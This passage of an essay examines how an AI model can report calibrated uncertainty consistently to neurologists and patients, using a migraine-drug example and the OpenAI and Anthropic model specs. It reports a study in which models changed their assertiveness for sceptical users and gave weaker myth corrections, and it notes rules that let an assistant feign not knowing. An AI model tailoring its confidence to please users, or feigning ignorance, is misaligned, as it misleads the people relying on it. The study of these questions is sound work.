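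The assistant is therefore more confident after talking to the neurologist, but only because her report is more reliable. If she asked it to write a note for the patient, it should still use the 99.9%. Opinions without new facts should have much less effect. When a user says "I'm a neurologist and I don't trust this drug," the assistant learns what one neurologist thinks, which is slight evidence about expert agreement and almost none about what the trials reported.

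### Rounder numbers and higher confidence

A vague claim is more likely to be true than a precise one, so an assistant can be surer of a rough figure it gives the patient than of a precise figure it gives the neurologist. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients responded in a sound trial, and nothing else is known about the drug. The probability that the true response rate is between 49% and 51% is about 0.47, and the probability that it is between 45% and 55% is about 0.998. The assistant could honestly tell the neurologist that it doesn't know the rate to within one percentage point, and tell the patient that it is almost certain the rate is about half.

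This doesn't conflict with the argument for fixed levels, which applies to a given claim. In general, if claim A implies claim B, then

P(B) ≥ P(A).

The assistant would be wrong to attach the higher confidence to the narrower claim, for example by telling the neurologist it was almost certain the rate was "50%, give or take one point".

OpenAI recommends round numbers and ranges when the assistant is unsure of a quantity. Its example is the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, for which "over 100" and "100–150" are acceptable answers but "127" is not. The assistant should also leave out details that it is unsure of and the answer doesn't need. For example, a patient doesn't need the exact number of people in each trial, so an assistant that is unsure of those numbers should omit them.

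Rounding can still change a decision. The overall probability in the migraine example is 44.4%, which rounds to 40% to the nearest ten. A patient with a break-even probability of 42% would take the drug at 44.4% and refuse it at 40%. Rounding in stages can produce a larger error, because 44.4% becomes 45% to the nearest five, and another program may then round 45% to 50%. Each simplified version should therefore start from the detailed figure, not an earlier simplification. If rounding could change the decision, the assistant can give the unrounded figure or say that the choice is close.

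### A rule for simplifying

These cases suggest that a simplified statement must follow from the detailed one and must not present one kind of uncertainty as another. The table applies this rule to six ways of simplifying the migraine answer.

| Simplified statement | Does it follow? | Is the doubt in the right place? |
|---|---|---|
| "As far as I remember, about half of the patients in the trials responded." | Yes | Yes |
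| "Half of patients respond." | No, because its probability is only 0.72 | No, because all the doubt about the rate has gone |
| "It's slightly less likely than not to work for you." | Yes | It combines the kinds but doesn't confuse them |
| "The trials may be wrong, so the true rate could be three to five in ten." | The range does, but the reason is incomplete | No, because some of the doubt is about the assistant's memory |
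| "Experts don't know how many patients respond." | No | No, because it presents the assistant's doubt as the experts' |
| "It might work for you." | Yes | Yes |

Leaving out a few words can break the rule. Without "in the trials", the first statement becomes a claim about patients in general, and the assistant's confidence in it should fall from 90% to 72%.

The answer that attributes all the uncertainty to the trials shows why the second part is necessary. Its range is always correct, since the true rate in the example is either 30% or 50%. But it gives a patient no reason to check the assistant's memory, even though that is the easiest doubt to remove. It also omits that 50% is more likely. A patient who gave both ends equal weight would estimate 40% and, with a break-even probability of 42%, would wrongly refuse the drug.

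"It might work for you" passes both parts of the rule but is nearly useless, because it would be just as true of a drug with a 5% chance of working. "At least one patient in ten responds" is true, but most people would take it to mean that the real figure is close to one in ten. The rule therefore needs a third part: the simplified statement must keep whatever could change the reader's decision and must not suggest anything false. This is close to OpenAI's definition of lying by omission as deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth".

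One way to apply the full rule is to imagine that the reader asks for more detail. A good simplification lets the assistant add to its answer without taking anything back. An assistant that said "As far as I remember, about half of the patients in the trials responded" can then explain that the trials may have been too favourable, whereas one that said "Half of patients respond" would have to correct itself, because the true figure may be 30%.

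Requiring a simplified statement to follow from the original is also safer than requiring the two to be similar. If each version follows from the one before it, the last follows from the first, however many times someone simplifies the text. When versions only have to be similar, small changes can add up and turn "could be" into "are", as they did in the X-ray sentences that Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase repeatedly.

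### The migraine answer for two readers

For the neurologist, the assistant could write:

"This is from memory and I haven't checked it. About 50% of the patients in the trials had at least a 50% reduction in migraine days. I'm about 90% sure of that figure. If it's correct, I think there's an 80% chance that the true response rate is the same. If I've misremembered the figure or the true rate is different, I'd expect the true rate to be about 30%. Overall, a patient like those in the trials has about a 44% chance of responding. I know of no test that predicts who will respond."

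For the patient, it could write:

"The drug has slightly less than an even chance of halving your migraine days. I'm fairly sure it did this for about half the people in the trials, but I'm answering from memory, so it's worth asking your doctor or pharmacist to check the results. The trials look fairly reliable, but if they overstated the benefit, the true figure may be nearer three in ten. Nobody can tell in advance whether it will help you."

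In the patient's version, the assistant uses fewer numbers, begins with the overall chance and suggests someone who can check the facts. Everything in it follows from the neurologist's version, and the doubts about the assistant, the trials and the outcome remain separate. Neither version includes neurologists' opinions of the drug, because the example doesn't specify them. If the assistant knew that neurologists were divided, it could give the neurologist the arguments on each side and tell the patient only that specialists disagree about how well the drug works.

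Experts and novices may understand the same wording differently. A neurologist may recognise "moderate certainty" as a GRADE rating, while a patient might think it means a fifty-fifty chance. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, even "I'm not sure" led more people to blame the question or the information than the AI, so the patient's version states directly that the assistant is relying on memory. Both readers should come away with the same levels of certainty, and the only way to find out whether they do is to ask them. If patients who read a draft put their chance at 60% on average and neurologists put it at 44%, the patients' draft needs rewriting even if every sentence in it is true.

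A developer could abuse this idea by exaggerating wherever they expect people to misunderstand. For example, an assistant might overstate a rare side effect because patients tend to ignore small risks. A figure or a short explanation would correct the misunderstanding without adding a false statement.

Patients may also need the warning about the assistant's memory more than neurologists do, because they are less likely to notice a wrong figure. In the previous section, checking the trial reports was worth 0.012 to the patient before subtracting the effort. If that effort amounts to 0.002 for a neurologist and 0.03 for a patient, only the neurologist gains by reading the reports herself. The patient can still ask somebody else or treat the answer with caution. Both versions should therefore include the warning, but the patient's version should make it more prominent and suggest an easy way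 to act on it.

This is not a reason to overstate the doubt. If an assistant that is 90% sure of its memory sounds only 60% sure to be on the safe side, a patient who takes it at its word will calculate an overall probability of

0.6 × 0.46 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.396.

With a break-even probability of 42%, the patient would refuse a drug worth taking, so understating confidence can do as much harm as overstating it.

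The next table applies the rule to each part of the answer.

| Part of the answer | Fixed for every reader | May be coarser | May be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | 90% that it remembers the trial result correctly | "I'm fairly sure, but this is from memory" | The percentage |
| Evidence strength | 80% that the trials give the true response rate | "The trials look fairly reliable" | The names, sizes and designs of the trials |
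| Expert agreement | How far neurologists accept a stated claim, and at what date | "Most specialists accept this" | The arguments on each side, or the whole subject if nobody disputes the claim |
| Outcome chance | 50% if the trials are right and 30% if they are not | "About half" and "about three in ten" | A margin of error too small to affect the decision |
| Overall probability | 44.4% | "Slightly less likely than not" | The figure itself, if the reader has the parts and how likely each is |

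Leaving something out is safe only if the reader will assume what is actually true. The IPCC's unstated "high confidence" is weak because it depends on readers making the right assumption. A patient who sees no warning will probably assume that the assistant has checked its facts, so the assistant can drop the warning that it is answering from memory once it has read the trial reports, but not just to save space.

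### How models respond to sceptical users

A model may change its levels to please the user. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) reviews earlier research showing that language models adjust their answers to signs of a user's identity and beliefs. On settled scientific questions, a model might offer false balance to a user who doubts the science.

In July 2026, Cheon reported testing this on three small open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about an established fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's own view. Cheon kept the content of each question the same and added a remark that was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. A program measured how often the answers used phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged or suggested false balance.

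No model gave falsely balanced answers after a single sceptical remark. On the climate questions, Llama's rate of consensus phrases rose from 0.066 to 0.185. The rate rose by 0.054 for Qwen, which also softened its tone, and by only 0.002 for Mistral. When the user expressed concern without scepticism, it made almost no difference, so the models were not just reacting to a more engaged user.

It is less clear whether Llama changed its certainty or only its emphasis. Ratings for accuracy and false balance, on a scale from 0 to 3, barely moved, because accuracy was already near the top and false balance near the bottom. A separate judge comparing pairs of Llama's answers found the one written for the strong sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. Telling a sceptic more about the consensus can be reasonable, since the sceptic has raised the subject. But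 it would break the rule if the neutral answer left readers thinking scientists were less united than the sceptic's answer did. Cheon did not measure what readers concluded.

The reaction also varied by subject in a way that the science does not explain. Scientists agree strongly on all three subjects, but Llama became much more assertive only about climate. Cheon combined the three types of phrase into one score by adding hedging and false balance and subtracting consensus assertion. For each step up in scepticism, Llama's score changed by −0.046 on climate. The published differences between subjects imply changes of

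−0.046 + 0.038 = −0.008 on evolution,

−0.046 + 0.051 = +0.005 on vaccines.

The near-zero result for vaccines combines two opposite changes. Under strong scepticism, Llama asserted the consensus more often when asked about facts (+0.049) and less often when it had to correct a myth (−0.050). A parent who doubts vaccines and repeats a myth could therefore get a weaker correction than one who repeats the same myth without expressing doubt. Qwen behaved similarly on vaccine facts and climate facts, so this pattern does not hold for all models.

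Longer conversations produced other changes. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate, Llama became less assertive when stating facts but more assertive when correcting myths, so its average showed little of the change. Qwen lost the most assertiveness overall, while Mistral, which had hardly reacted to a single remark, became more assertive. Cheon used only a modest number of questions here, so the sizes of the changes are uncertain.

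A model can also keep its answers constant for a bad reason. Cheon trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The best probe was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon infers that Mistral stayed steady because it largely failed to register the scepticism. Cheon also altered this kind of activity in Llama to test whether it causes the behaviour, but the results were inconclusive. If Cheon is right about Mistral, its steadiness has little merit, because a model that picks up little about its reader will probably not adapt its vocabulary or detail either.

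Cheon did not test the newest or largest models, and a sceptic is not the same as a novice. A model could resist pressure from sceptics and still sound more certain with patients than with neurologists. A similar design could test this by putting "I'm a neurologist", "I'm a patient" or an irrelevant job such as "I'm a teacher" before the same question. The researchers would ask the model how confident it is in its memory, how it rates the evidence and how likely the outcome is. They would then repeat the test with each person supplying the same new fact.

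The test would need many samples because models answer identical prompts differently. If a stated probability typically varies by 10 percentage points, about 390 answers for neurologists and 390 for patients would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 2 points between the two groups. Real neurologists and patients should also read the answers and report what levels they understood, since a model could state the same numbers to everyone and still mislead one group with the surrounding text.

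### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec comes close to requiring an assistant to report the same level of expert agreement to every user. It says that on objective questions, the facts in an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased", and that the assistant should not change its position just to agree with the user. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The assistant can adapt its explanation to the user's doubts by acknowledging why the horizon looks flat and explaining how ships disappear over it, but it keeps telling the user that scientists agree the Earth is round.

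The instructions on expressing uncertainty have less authority. OpenAI ranks them as "guidelines", the lowest level, which context alone can override. A technical question from a neurologist could be enough to justify percentages, which the assistant otherwise avoids unless asked. The rules against lying and flattery rank higher, and only an explicit instruction can override them. Personalisation can't override anything above a guideline. If a user has asked for short, confident answers, the assistant could drop some of its hedges, but not one whose absence would mislead the user.

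OpenAI also suggests phrases such as "If my sources are correct" and "If my information is up to date" for cases where the source of the doubt matters. These help to distinguish the kinds of uncertainty. To make the same distinction for the migraine patient, an AI could say "If I'm remembering the trials correctly".

Its ranking of outcomes is less suited to the migraine question. The ranking goes from a confident right answer (best) to a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (worst). This works for a fact such as the number of the trigeminal nerve. But if the patient asks whether the drug will work, a flat "no" has a 55.6% chance of being right, which would make it the best outcome. An accurate "about 44%" has no obvious place in the ranking, because one patient's result can't show whether it was right.

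Some of OpenAI's rules deliberately allow false expressions of doubt. In one example, a developer tells the assistant to hide which model it is based on, and the assistant may reply "I'm not sure" when a user asks. If a direct answer would reveal confidential or dangerous information, the assistant should respond as if it didn't know. A reply such as "I'm not aware of any" is therefore not always an honest report of the model's confidence. OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use, and there are good reasons not to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon.

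OpenAI has revised the document since then, so some of this wording may have changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update in August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises, and removed outdated guidance written before reasoning models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow the document. Paired questions from neurologists and patients would be a useful addition.

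Anthropic's rule that its model should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has more directly implies that experts and novices should get the same confidence levels, though it doesn't mention expertise. If the model is 90% confident in its memory of the trials, it must convey 90% to both the neurologist and the patient. The rule also covers the model's beliefs about the evidence and the outcome, as long as the model keeps those beliefs separate. Anthropic describes the constitution as the final authority on how it wants its general-access models to behave, but notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

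Anthropic allows an assistant to leave out the odds when someone with a difficult diagnosis doesn't want to hear them. This is compatible with the argument for fixed levels. The patient's doctor could ask the same assistant and get the figure, and the two answers would not conflict, because the patient's answer would contain no figure. If the patient then asked, "So it will probably work?" about a treatment with a 20% chance of working, the assistant could not agree, but it could ask whether the patient wants to know the odds after all.
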